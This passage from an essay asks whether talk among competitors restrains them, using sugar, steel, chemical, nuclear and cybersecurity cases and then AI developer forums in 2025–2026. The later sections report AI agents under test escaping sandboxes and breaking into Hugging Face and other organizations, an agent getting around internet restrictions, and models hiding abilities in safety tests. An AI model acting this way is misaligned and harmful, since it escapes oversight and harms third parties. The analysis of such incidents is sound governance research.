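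*The new terrain of global governance* gives a larger total because it uses a broader definition, counting any organization founded with a non-binding instrument as informal. It finds that these make up a third of all organizations in operation and, unlike Vabulas and Snidal, that they are similar in size to formal ones. Its yearly data on the memberships of 195 countries would let researchers study disputes between members of informal bodies, as Shannon and colleagues did for members of formal ones.

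Some informal bodies do more than hold discussions. The Missile Technology Control Regime has no treaty but requires its 35 members to follow a common export policy. Members of the Proliferation Security Initiative, another informal body, have seized shipments related to weapons of mass destruction. Vabulas and Snidal also leave out contacts between only two states, such as the Moscow–Washington hotline and the yearly naval reviews. A good test would have to separate informal bodies that only hold discussions from those that also act, and include bilateral channels.

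### States that already get on

Friendly states are more likely to join the same organizations, and they would seldom fight anyway. Vabulas and Snidal describe informal bodies mainly as places for discussion among states that already share preferences on an issue. Researchers could therefore find that members have fewer disputes even if their meetings achieve nothing.

Suppose researchers observe 1,000 friendly pairs of states, each with a 1 percent chance of a dispute in a given year, and 1,000 hostile pairs, each with a 5 percent chance. A forum that has no effect attracts 800 of the friendly pairs and 200 of the hostile ones. On average, the pairs in the forum have 18 disputes a year and the rest have 42, so the forum seems to cut the risk by more than half.

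The bias can also run in the opposite direction, because states may set up a forum when they fear war. The second row below shows a hypothetical forum that halves every member's risk but attracts 800 hostile pairs and only 200 friendly ones.

| | Disputes among pairs in the forum | Disputes among other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No effect, mostly friendly pairs join | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| Risk halved, mostly hostile pairs join | 2.1% | 1.8% |

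In the second row, a useful forum looks slightly harmful. Both patterns occur in practice. China, Russia and three Central Asian states had a history of border disputes when they formed the Shanghai Five, an informal group, in 1996. Vabulas and Snidal say the group's informality suited states with such differences, and credit it with helping to settle the borders.

Researchers could correct for this if they could measure how well two states got on before they joined. In 1998, Erik Gartzke, one of Boehmer's co-authors, used similar voting in the UN General Assembly as a sign of similar preferences, and found that it accounted for much of the absence of disputes between democracies. Oneal and Russett replied that democracy itself makes states vote alike, and Gartzke took up their objection in *Preferences and the Democratic Peace* (2000). Studies of forums face the same difficulty. Without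 a control for similar aims, the estimated effect of a forum will include the effect of friendly relations that predated it. But if regular meetings bring members' aims closer together, adding that control will remove part of the meetings' own effect.

Shannon and colleagues' model corrects for differences between states that get into disputes and those that don't, which could distort estimates of how long disputes last. It does not correct for differences between states that join international organizations and those that don't.

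A stronger design would follow the same pair before and after it joined, or study pairs that joined for reasons unrelated to their relations with each other. For example, a regulator might invite every AI developer above a certain size to a forum. The later conduct of two companies brought together this way would be better evidence of the forum's effect than that of two companies that had asked to meet.

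### What a dispute count leaves out

A state might send warships to a disputed reef knowing how its neighbor will respond, or wrongly believing that the neighbor will back down. Either way, it counts as one dispute in the data. Members of an organization may have fewer disputes because they understand one another better, because they fear sanctions, or because they have less to fight about.

Shannon and colleagues found an indirect sign of bluffing. Pairs of states that were unusually likely to enter disputes, for reasons the model didn't capture, also tended to end them sooner than expected. Shannon and colleagues take this to mean that some states with little resolve start a dispute to bluff an opponent, then give way once combat seems likely. Such a state may have misjudged its opponent's resolve, or it may have known that the bluff would probably fail and thought it worth trying.

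Dispute counts also miss miscalculations that never lead to a threat of force. One such error drove the missile race of the late 1950s, but building missiles is not in itself a militarized dispute. Two AI developers that cut their safety tests because each misjudged the other's progress would not appear in these data either.

Researchers could measure beliefs more directly by comparing what governments thought about their rivals with what later proved true. Declassified intelligence estimates of missile numbers would allow this for some Cold War rivals. For AI developers, researchers could collect sealed forecasts of competitors' release dates before and after a forum's meetings, and compare their accuracy with that of forecasts from developers that did not attend.

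## Trade associations and industry self-regulation

Researchers can seldom compare what happened at a forum with what its members believed, because companies rarely let outsiders read what they say about their competitors. The Sugar Institute, the trade association of American cane sugar refiners from 1928 to 1936, is an exception. Louis Place, a vice president of one of the smaller refiners, took notes on its meetings from January 1929 to July 1930. He wrote them for about six colleagues, so they are fairly candid, although he had strong views about how the Institute should work.

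The experiments and the Cold War cases suggest that talk works better when members want the same thing or can later see what the others did. The sugar refiners all wanted higher prices, but each could gain by secretly undercutting the rest. Chemical makers, nuclear operators and banks have formed associations to improve safety. Their members have different interests from the refiners and different knowledge of one another, so comparing these industries gives a rough test of whether those two conditions matter. A forum's purpose also matters, since one that keeps its members from punishing each other by mistake may do nothing to make them more careful.

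### Suspicion among the sugar refiners

By 1927 the sugar refiners could make far more sugar than they could sell. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Sugar Institute v. United States* (1936), they sold at least 30 percent of their sugar that year at a secret discount, although five refiners never gave any. A refiner could find out roughly what its competitors charged but not what a particular customer had paid. Refiners also feared that buyers were inventing better offers from other refiners.

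If a refiner believed an invented offer, it might cut its price to match a discount nobody had given, and its competitors might then cut theirs. But not all the price-cutting came from mistakes. With so much idle capacity, a refiner had a reason to undercut the others even if it knew exactly what they charged. The trial court attributed the 1927 fall in profits largely to other causes, including overproduction and a public "slimness campaign".

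Fourteen of the 15 sugar refiners founded the Sugar Institute in January 1928. Genesove and Mullin (1999), in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, explain that it never fixed prices or gave members quotas. Its Code of Ethics required members to announce their prices publicly and give no secret discounts. The code also banned arrangements that could hide a discount. For example, a sugar broker could not also own a warehouse, because he might store a favored customer's sugar for free.

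### Accusations before price cuts

In a 2001 article based on the same notes, *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, the two economists concluded that members used the weekly meetings to work out what a vague rule meant in a new situation, explain conduct that might look like cheating, and try to establish whether anyone had cheated. Some members did cheat, but the others retaliated only in limited ways. Standard theories of cartels predicted that fear of a price war would prevent any cheating.

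In March 1929, California and Hawaiian (C&H), a large western refiner that had not yet joined the Institute, suspected its eastern competitors of taking business from it. The Institute wanted customers to collect their sugar within 30 days of buying it, and C&H thought the eastern refiners were allowing more time. Its president planned to return to San Francisco and check the company's sales around the country. If its share had fallen, he would cut the price to 4.75 cents a pound.

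He at least planned to look at the evidence before retaliating, but he could not tell from his own sales figures whether competitors had broken the rule or just had a good month. The Institute's executive secretary, Judge Ballou, told the members that if they all reported their sales, nobody could develop an "imaginary grievance" of this kind.

A more serious dispute arose in January 1930. Customers ordered a quantity of sugar first and chose the grades later. Refiners told one another how much of the sugar they had sold still had no grade chosen, because a large amount near the deadline suggested that a refiner would let its customers take delivery late. Before one meeting, the representative of National, the second-largest refiner, said he had proof that others were falsifying these reports. He said National would stop reporting its own figures and stop making its customers take delivery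 on time.

At the meeting, American, the largest refiner, and Spreckels, a smaller one, admitted that they had accepted "dummy" instructions from the grocery chain A&P, which intended to cancel them later. National had refused similar instructions from A&P. A week later, National agreed to resume its reports on the understanding that everyone would report honestly.

The meeting helped settle the dispute before it became a price war, but National's suspicion of cheating was correct, so there was no misunderstanding to clear up. In Awaya and Krishna's model of unverifiable sales reports, a price war follows automatically when two firms' reports differ, but the refiners could ask why. In a few other cases, odd figures turned out to come from honest confusion about how to classify a contract. If Company A heard that Company B had trained a larger model than the two had agreed on, a meeting might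 establish whether B had cheated or had counted its computing power differently. But A might have no evidence, whereas National already had some from a shared customer.

### What the refiners would not share

The refiners shared some kinds of information much more readily than others.

| Information | Other sources | What the Institute's members did |
|---|---|---|
| Production and deliveries | Raw sugar imports and a trade journal's estimates | Reported weekly; the Institute circulated totals |
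| Undelivered contracts | Customers and brokers | Reported, and saw one another's individual figures |
| Sales | No published figures | Some reported until May 1930, when the Institute gave up |

American's president said it was "no one's business" how much sugar his company sold. With a quarter of the market and refineries in five cities, American could probably judge demand without help, and the others would have learned a great deal from its figures. After it refused, the second- and third-largest members and a smaller one also stopped reporting.

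Ballou then sent the sales totals only to members that contributed to them. This worked for a while. C&H joined the Institute in September 1929 but stopped reporting its sales the following February because five other refiners were not reporting theirs. By May only four southern refiners were still reporting. They could learn little about the national market from a total for four companies, but could infer a lot about each other, so continuing to report became less useful and riskier.

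A forum of AI developers could have the same trouble with its strongest member. The leading developer learns the least from the others' reports and reveals the most in its own, so a threat to cut it off from the shared information would not worry it much. If it left, weaker members might leave too.

Genesove and Mullin found no sign that members falsified their statistics, apart from the reports on undelivered contracts. Nobody audited the production figures, but brokers, customers and purchases of raw sugar provided other evidence, and a false report would have had to be consistent with all of it. Some members may also have felt that lying was worse than refusing to answer. The table shows that members were most willing to report what others could partly work out. Genesove and Mullin point out that refiners may have had little to lose by reporting such figures, or that the figures may have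 been available to others because they were less sensitive.

### Investigators whom members could turn away

The Sugar Institute could investigate, so it was not purely an informal forum. From May 1929, its Enforcement Committee could hire outside firms to find out whether brokers, warehouses and customers had forbidden ties. It also sent accountants to check the sugar that refiners were storing near distant markets. Members rejected some of the investigators. When an Institute employee reported that a customer of the refiner Godchaux was linked to warehouses, Godchaux objected and said the man would never enter its offices again. The committee agreed to a new investigation by an outside firm.

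Members could also withdraw their permission for audits. Godchaux refused an audit of its stored sugar in November 1929 because the Institute did not know where its competitor Colonial was storing sugar and so could not audit Colonial too. Expelling a member required a two-thirds vote of the directors present, and Genesove and Mullin think expulsion was never likely. Members could more easily put pressure on the brokers and warehouses below them in the supply chain, and often blacklisted those that broke the rules.

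We therefore cannot tell how much of the Institute's success came from talk alone. The refiners seem to have wanted more checking. In 1933, when a new law allowed industries to propose their own codes, they drafted one that would have let the Institute's successor audit any member without asking and demand whatever statistics it needed. A refiner that broke the code would have owed damages and could have lost its license to operate. The secretary of agriculture rejected the draft because it did too little to protect consumers.

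### Why the Supreme Court ruled against them

Consumers had reason to worry about the refiners' cooperation, because they had benefited from the mistaken price cuts that it helped the refiners avoid. Within a year of its founding, the Institute had doubled the refiners' Lerner index, which is the gap between the price and the cost of producing one more unit, as a share of the price. For sugar that cost $95 to produce and sold for $100, doubling the index would raise the price to about $105.60.

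The government sued the Institute in 1931, and in March 1936 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld most of the trial court's ruling against it. The Court accepted that competitors may collect and publish statistics, and it did not object to refiners announcing prices in advance, as they had done before the Institute existed. It objected to the steps they had taken to make everyone stick to the announced prices, which prevented even fair price competition. It also objected that members had kept some statistics from buyers, who had a legitimate interest in them. The Institute's members then dissolved it.

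The Court's distinction is a problem for anyone who wants a forum to produce restraint. The Court tolerated the refiners' exchange of information, but the refiners needed more than that to restrain one another, so they had built rules and investigations around it. An agreement among AI companies to slow down would be meant to protect the public rather than to raise prices, but competition law may still limit what they can agree to.

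### The steelmakers' dinners

After a financial panic in 1907, Elbert Gary, the chairman of US Steel, began inviting the heads of competing steel companies to dinner to discuss prices. The "Gary dinners" continued until 1911 without a code, regular statistics or investigators. Genesove and Mullin describe them as the steel industry's equivalent of the Sugar Institute, and as a way for US Steel to tell the smaller companies what it intended to do.

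Steel prices held up surprisingly well at first despite weak demand. By early 1909, however, so many companies were quietly undercutting the agreed prices that US Steel gave up defending them and cut its own. The dinners later resumed their role, but the government cited them as evidence when it sued to break up US Steel in 1911. In 1920 the Supreme Court declined to break up the company, partly because it had abandoned such meetings before the suit.

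US Steel made about half of the country's steel, so the other producers had good reason to listen. The historian Naomi Lamoreaux argues that after 1902 the company cut its prices whenever demand was weak, which taught the others to limit their output in recessions. Gary's statements over dinner were credible largely because his guests had seen what his company could do to them. A forum of AI developers of roughly equal strength would have no member able to discipline the rest.

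### The chemical industry's safety program

Sugar and steel companies wanted restraint that was profitable if everyone kept to it, but safety often costs money, and much of the benefit goes to outsiders. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association for chemical companies, launched a program called Responsible Care in October 1989. By 1990, 58 percent of Americans had an unfavorable opinion of the chemical industry.

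Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies to reduce their waste but not by how much, so in theory a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. Members met thousands of times a year to discuss problems and compare methods, and leading companies could use the meetings to embarrass slow ones. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for breaking the codes.

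In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They used a federal inventory in which factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Member companies, which numbered 130 in 1990 and 160 in 1996, owned about a third of the facilities.

King and Lenox weighted the pounds of each chemical released, because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. They based the weights on the smallest accidental spill that companies must report to the government. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and measured how far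 each plant was above or below that estimate.

The companies that joined were larger and better known than the rest, and dirtier than others in the same line of business. After 1990 they improved their relative emissions more slowly than nonmembers did. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. However, this method can detect an effect of membership only from companies that joined or left after 1990, and few did. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying the program did harm, but they found no evidence that it helped members improve.

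The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by almost half over the decade, but improvement sped up after 1990 mainly among companies outside Responsible Care. Members improved no faster than before, though anyone who looked only at the total could easily have credited the program. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn critics' attention to nonmembers. Alternatively, members may have reported their early emissions more fully than nonmembers did, or may have already made the easiest cuts.

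The case also suggests that a forum can fail even when members can see one another's conduct. The emissions reports were public, so members could look up a competitor's figures. But a chemical company lost little when a competitor's plant polluted a river a thousand miles away, whereas sugar refiners lost customers when one of them secretly cut its price. All the members wanted a better reputation for the industry, and each could share in it without cleaning up its own plants. King and Lenox add that membership made good and bad companies harder to tell apart, and that a company could cite its membership as proof of good faith after an accident. A careless AI developer might join a safety forum for the same reasons.

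### Fewer accidents but not less pollution

Companies choose whether to join such a program, so members may differ from nonmembers in ways researchers can't see. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this in data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used factors that affected a company's decision to join but should not have affected pollution at the plant being studied. They found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants outside the program, a result at least as unfavorable as King and Lenox's.

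More encouragingly, the same two economists found that Responsible Care made accidents less likely. Their study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), covered 2,963 plants over the same years. It relied on the fact that companies under pressure from pollution regulators were more likely to join, and assumed that this pressure did not itself affect accidents. That assumption is open to doubt, because a company that replaces old equipment to satisfy a pollution inspector may also make its plant safer.

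If both results are right, they may differ because of who is harmed. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* puts the losses from accidents in the American chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its workers, so its managers have a reason to use what they learn from other companies about preventing one. They have less reason to use advice on cutting emissions that harm other people. Similarly, an AI developer might readily copy a competitor's method for stopping models from deleting customers' files, but not an expensive test for dangers that would mostly affect outsiders.

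Outside auditors cannot explain the fall in accidents, because Responsible Care did not require independent certification of all its members until 2005. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compares accidents at 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010, matching members with similar nonmembers before and after the change. This tests certification better than members' accident records alone because it accounts for industry-wide trends. The comparison must still separate the auditors' effect from that of other reforms. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry had already defended itself against King and Lenox's findings by pointing to a new management system that replaced the old codes and a mandatory security program with outside verification.

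King came to think that meetings and outside pressure work best together. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business article on his research, says that effective programs rely on activist groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, and often on third parties to check them. They also include forums, because members need somewhere to negotiate new rules as circumstances change. The sugar refiners used their meetings similarly, to work out how a vague rule applied to a new situation.

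### Reactor operators who inspect one another

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year and gave it the power to inspect their plants. About once every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers from competing companies. The team watches the operators at work, examines records and rates the plant from 1 to 5. The ratings are confidential, but the chief executives hear them at a yearly meeting, and the ratings affect what a company pays for insurance.

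According to King and Lenox, the political scientist Joseph Rees considers INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at a reactor, fell at a typical American plant from about seven a year in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. But the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience, so the fall can't be credited to INPO alone.

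Rees points out that nuclear companies had several advantages that the chemical industry lacked. There were fewer of them, and government regulation limited competition between them. They also knew that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country, so each company had a direct interest in how the others ran their plants. Finally, the Commission was what Rees calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice showed it a confidential assessment of a plant, and in one case the Commission ordered the plant to shut down.

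Even inspections did not always lead to quick improvement. INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the people who could have acted on this accurate information did not. The Commission closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The company's top executives left the following year, after INPO took its complaints to the board.

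AI developers compete much more fiercely than electric utilities did, and engineers from one company who inspected another's models could learn valuable secrets. Developers might still accept some inspection out of a shared fear of what one bad accident would do to the whole industry. The chemical industry had the same fear after Bhopal, but its self-regulation program did not require inspections for its first 15 years.

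### Warnings about hackers

Companies that share warnings about cyberattacks are in a better position, because their main opponent is outside the group. In 1998 the US government encouraged each important industry to set up an information sharing and analysis center. Financial companies opened theirs in 1999, and energy, health care and many other industries also have them. Members exchange the internet addresses that attackers use, samples of fraudulent emails and malicious software, and advice on newly discovered weaknesses. They usually label each message to show how widely the recipient may share it.

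A bank that receives such a warning can check its own records for the suspicious address, so it does not have to trust the sender much. The sender gains little by lying and may be the next to need a warning. Cheap talk should be most informative under these conditions.

Companies are more reluctant to disclose that an attack succeeded, how much it cost them or what they did wrong. Such news can frighten customers, attract lawsuits and help competitors. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected American companies from some lawsuits and competition claims if they shared technical warnings, but it didn't require them to share anything, including their own failures.

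Many companies also prefer receiving warnings to sending them. The Department of Homeland Security set up an automated system for sharing warnings under the 2015 law. In mid-2018, only six organizations outside the federal government were contributing to it, although many more received its data. Recipients complained that the warnings often lacked the details they needed to act on them. In 2024, the department's inspector general reported that the number of warnings shared through the system fell 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, partly because one major contributor had stopped sending them.

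These figures measure activity rather than security. Researchers have struggled to show how many break-ins the centers prevent, because a company that blocks an address after a warning seldom learns whether it would have been attacked. Comparing members with nonmembers has the same flaw here as in the chemical industry, since companies that take security seriously are more likely to join. Members report cases in which a warning from one bank helped others stop the same attack, but they have little reason to publicize warnings that were useless or came too late.

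AI developers could exchange similar warnings about prompts that trick models into ignoring their safety rules. A company that received one could try the prompt on its own model within minutes, and the sender would reveal little about its plans. It would be harder to report that a new model had hidden some of its abilities during a safety test. Competitors might not be able to reproduce the result, and explaining it might require the sender to reveal what the model could do.

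## Forums of AI companies

AI companies have had a body for exchanging such warnings since July 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies began publicly discussing whether to slow down together, and three of the companies started planning a second body to set safety standards. These efforts are the most direct evidence on talk between AI developers, but many are only months old, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies.

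### What the Frontier Model Forum's members may share

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, the forum identifies good safety practices, supports research and helps companies, governments and researchers share information. Its members fund it, and their representatives sit on its board. It claims no power to inspect or punish them, so it is an informal forum.

The forum's executive director told Congress that it had six members (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). All are American. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes Elon Musk's xAI as the only major developer outside the forum, but this ignores the Chinese companies. Because it has no Chinese members, the forum can't correct what American and Chinese developers believe about one another.

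In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement on sharing information. As the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains, it covers three kinds:

- weaknesses in models, including "jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal or manipulate a model
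- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as hacking, helping to make biological weapons or acting without human control.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* still lists only these three. If Company A reports that its unreleased model can break into computer networks by itself, Company B learns something about A's progress. But the list does not include training schedules, release dates or how long a company plans to test a model, the things the two companies misjudged in the opening example.

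The agreement also restricts what members do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, designing safety tests and preparing for incidents. A company could probably cite a rival's report when deciding to test its own model for longer, because the uses include internal safety policies. It could not use the report to plan a competing product. The full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how anyone would enforce it, as the online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out.

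### What members have exchanged

Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum had arranged for researchers at other member companies to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on misuse. In February 2026, the forum announced in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had exchanged security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. In May, it added that these exchanges had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

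It described no particular fix and gave no figures, and it has an interest in reporting success. The claim is still plausible, because jailbreaks are easy for the recipient to check and reveal little about the sender.

The online article *Frontier Model Forum*, which relays a Bloomberg report, describes another exchange in April 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pooled their methods for detecting "distillation" by Chinese competitors, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Like banks that warn each other about hackers, the three companies faced an opponent outside the group. The exchange may have protected them from copying, but they would have learned little about one another from it. Chinese developers could reasonably have seen the forum as an alliance against them.

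### The attack on Hugging Face

A harder case arose in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, the AI agents taking the test found a way to communicate through a shared software repository. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, because they expected to find some of the answers there. The agreement would have allowed OpenAI to tell the other members, since the incident involved both hacking and agents acting without human control.

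The forum could hardly have warned its members before the attack was public, because Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July. At most, members could have learned who was responsible a little earlier than everyone else. There is no public evidence that they did, but a confidential warning might leave no public trace, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that the forum failed.

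On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April. Two members of the forum therefore had evidence of the same danger. If Anthropic had noticed the first break-in at the time and told the others, OpenAI might have checked more carefully whether its own agents could get out. It is not publicly known when Anthropic noticed or what it told the other members.

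The forum's May paper, written two months before the attack, recommends voluntary channels for reporting near misses and other early signs of trouble. It also warns that companies will share less if they fear legal liability, regulatory penalties or a competitive disadvantage. A company whose model has just attacked someone else's network has reason to fear all three, so members may find it hardest to share the incidents that other members most need to know about.

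### A public debate about slowing down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 people signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not promise to slow down themselves.

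On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to improve their models more slowly. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies and democratic governments govern the pace together, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed only to the first proposal.

The Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) quotes the replies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk called Amodei "right". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported pacing and had proposed a body in July to test models before release. The table compares what the four companies' leaders said with what the companies did.

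| Company | What its leader said | What the company did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developers must slow down | Released new models in September and November, began admitting evaluators, and put off training its next model by at least six weeks |
| OpenAI | Agreed, and promised to admit evaluators | Paused some training in September after an agent got around its internet restrictions |
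| Google | Supported pacing and outside tests | Released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November |
| xAI | Agreed | Announced no specific step in Musk's reply |

The Google figure needs some caution because it comes from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a site that reposts other outlets' stories. Even if the figure is accurate, Google's releases would not have broken a promise, because a company can support a joint slowdown without offering to slow down alone.

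Aumann's objection applies to most of these statements, since every company would like its rivals to slow down. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei wrote. The leader would keep its lead if everyone slowed equally. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed Amodei's plan.

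The promise to admit evaluators was more informative than the general support for pacing because it was specific and outsiders can check whether evaluators have arrived. It was also the only part of the plan that a rival immediately offered to match. The most visible effect of the exchange was therefore to spread a form of verification. There is no sign that any company changed its schedule because of what another said.

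Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma. If their leaders mean what they say, the situation is closer to an assurance game, in which each company would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same. But a leader who intended to race regardless would say the same things. Amodei argued for regulation partly because it would cover companies that are "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

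### How Anthropic's stated intentions changed

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A rival that had counted on the old pledge would have been wrong about Anthropic's future conduct, even if Anthropic had made the pledge sincerely.

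By June, Anthropic was offering to slow down if every rival did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. A player in an assurance game would make this offer, but it is also safe for a company that expects at least one rival to refuse. The post calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

Then, in November, Anthropic announced a delay that did not depend on its rivals. It had postponed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anyone who had relied on the February policy would probably have expected less restraint.

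Within ten months, Anthropic gave up an unconditional promise, made a conditional one, and acted without waiting for the condition to be met. Each change may have been sincere. A forum that met every quarter could have kept its members up to date on these changes, but the members could not have learned there in February what Anthropic would decide in November.

### Who could check the delay

A delay is an action that loses a company time, so it should be more credible than a statement of support. But Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know it had happened. Outsiders had not seen the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to start.

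The post's answer is that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October. In its prospectus, the document that a company must publish before selling shares, it said that it had put off training a new model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits and penalties, so the author believes that Anthropic did postpone something. Lindsay's standard is that information is credible when the sender would lose by faking it. By that standard, the prospectus was better evidence than either of Amodei's essays, and rivals could read it five weeks before he published the second one.

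The delay came with other measures that would be hard to fake. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees, some of them senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. Rivals often hear about such moves from people they try to hire. Anthropic also stopped using each new frontier model for research on more capable successors during the 14 days after training. That rule is much harder to observe from outside, and it exempts safety research, a category Anthropic itself defines.

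It is also unclear how much the delay cost Anthropic. Its share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, carried by WPXI. Some of that rise may have come from funds that had to buy the shares that day because the company was joining a stock index. But investors evidently did not treat the delay as a serious loss, so rivals had less reason to see it as a sacrifice.

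Verification gave rivals less reassurance. Some weeks earlier, Anthropic had let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. A competitor could accept both the estimate and the delay, and conclude that Anthropic would still be ahead in the spring. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, accurate news that a strong rival is close can lead a developer to cut its precautions.

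### The planned Standards Authority

In July, Hassabis proposed a body that the US government would back and AI companies would fund. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, but would later have to pass the body's tests to sell in the United States. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

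Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies now planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, probably as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. One news aggregator claimed in October that it had launched, but as of early December neither the companies nor any established news outlet appears to have confirmed this, so the body is best treated as still planned.

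*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (Li, 2026), a summary of the report for a Chinese financial news site, gives the fullest account of the authority's planned work. The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself, because a government center already does some of this. They did not expect Meta or most developers of openly released models to be in the first round of assessments.

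If the authority tested models or sent in auditors, it would go beyond an informal forum. It is patterned on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, which can fine or expel brokers under the supervision of a government agency. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers the authority would have. Without such powers or government backing, it could resemble Responsible Care in its early years more than the nuclear industry's inspectors, who could turn to a regulator.

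According to Li, the White House had considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an order, but the effort stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Like the informal organizations Roger describes, the body may end up weak because powerful parties preferred it that way. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organization would solve much, and suggested that companies sometimes create one to answer public concern.

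If every member had to submit its models for testing 30 days before release, the testers would know who was about to release one. They could tell Company A that no rival member was skipping its tests without revealing any rival's release date. Sugaya and Wolitzky's work on selective disclosure suggests why such an intermediary might do better than full openness. The testers would also see the models themselves instead of relying on members' reports. But they couldn't reassure Company A about a developer that had not joined, which might be the one it worried about most.

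### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on controlling their most advanced AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the signatories as SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. At a meeting on 3 December, they and the government agreed on these dates:

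| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for making sure that models don't get into computer systems unexpectedly |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place |
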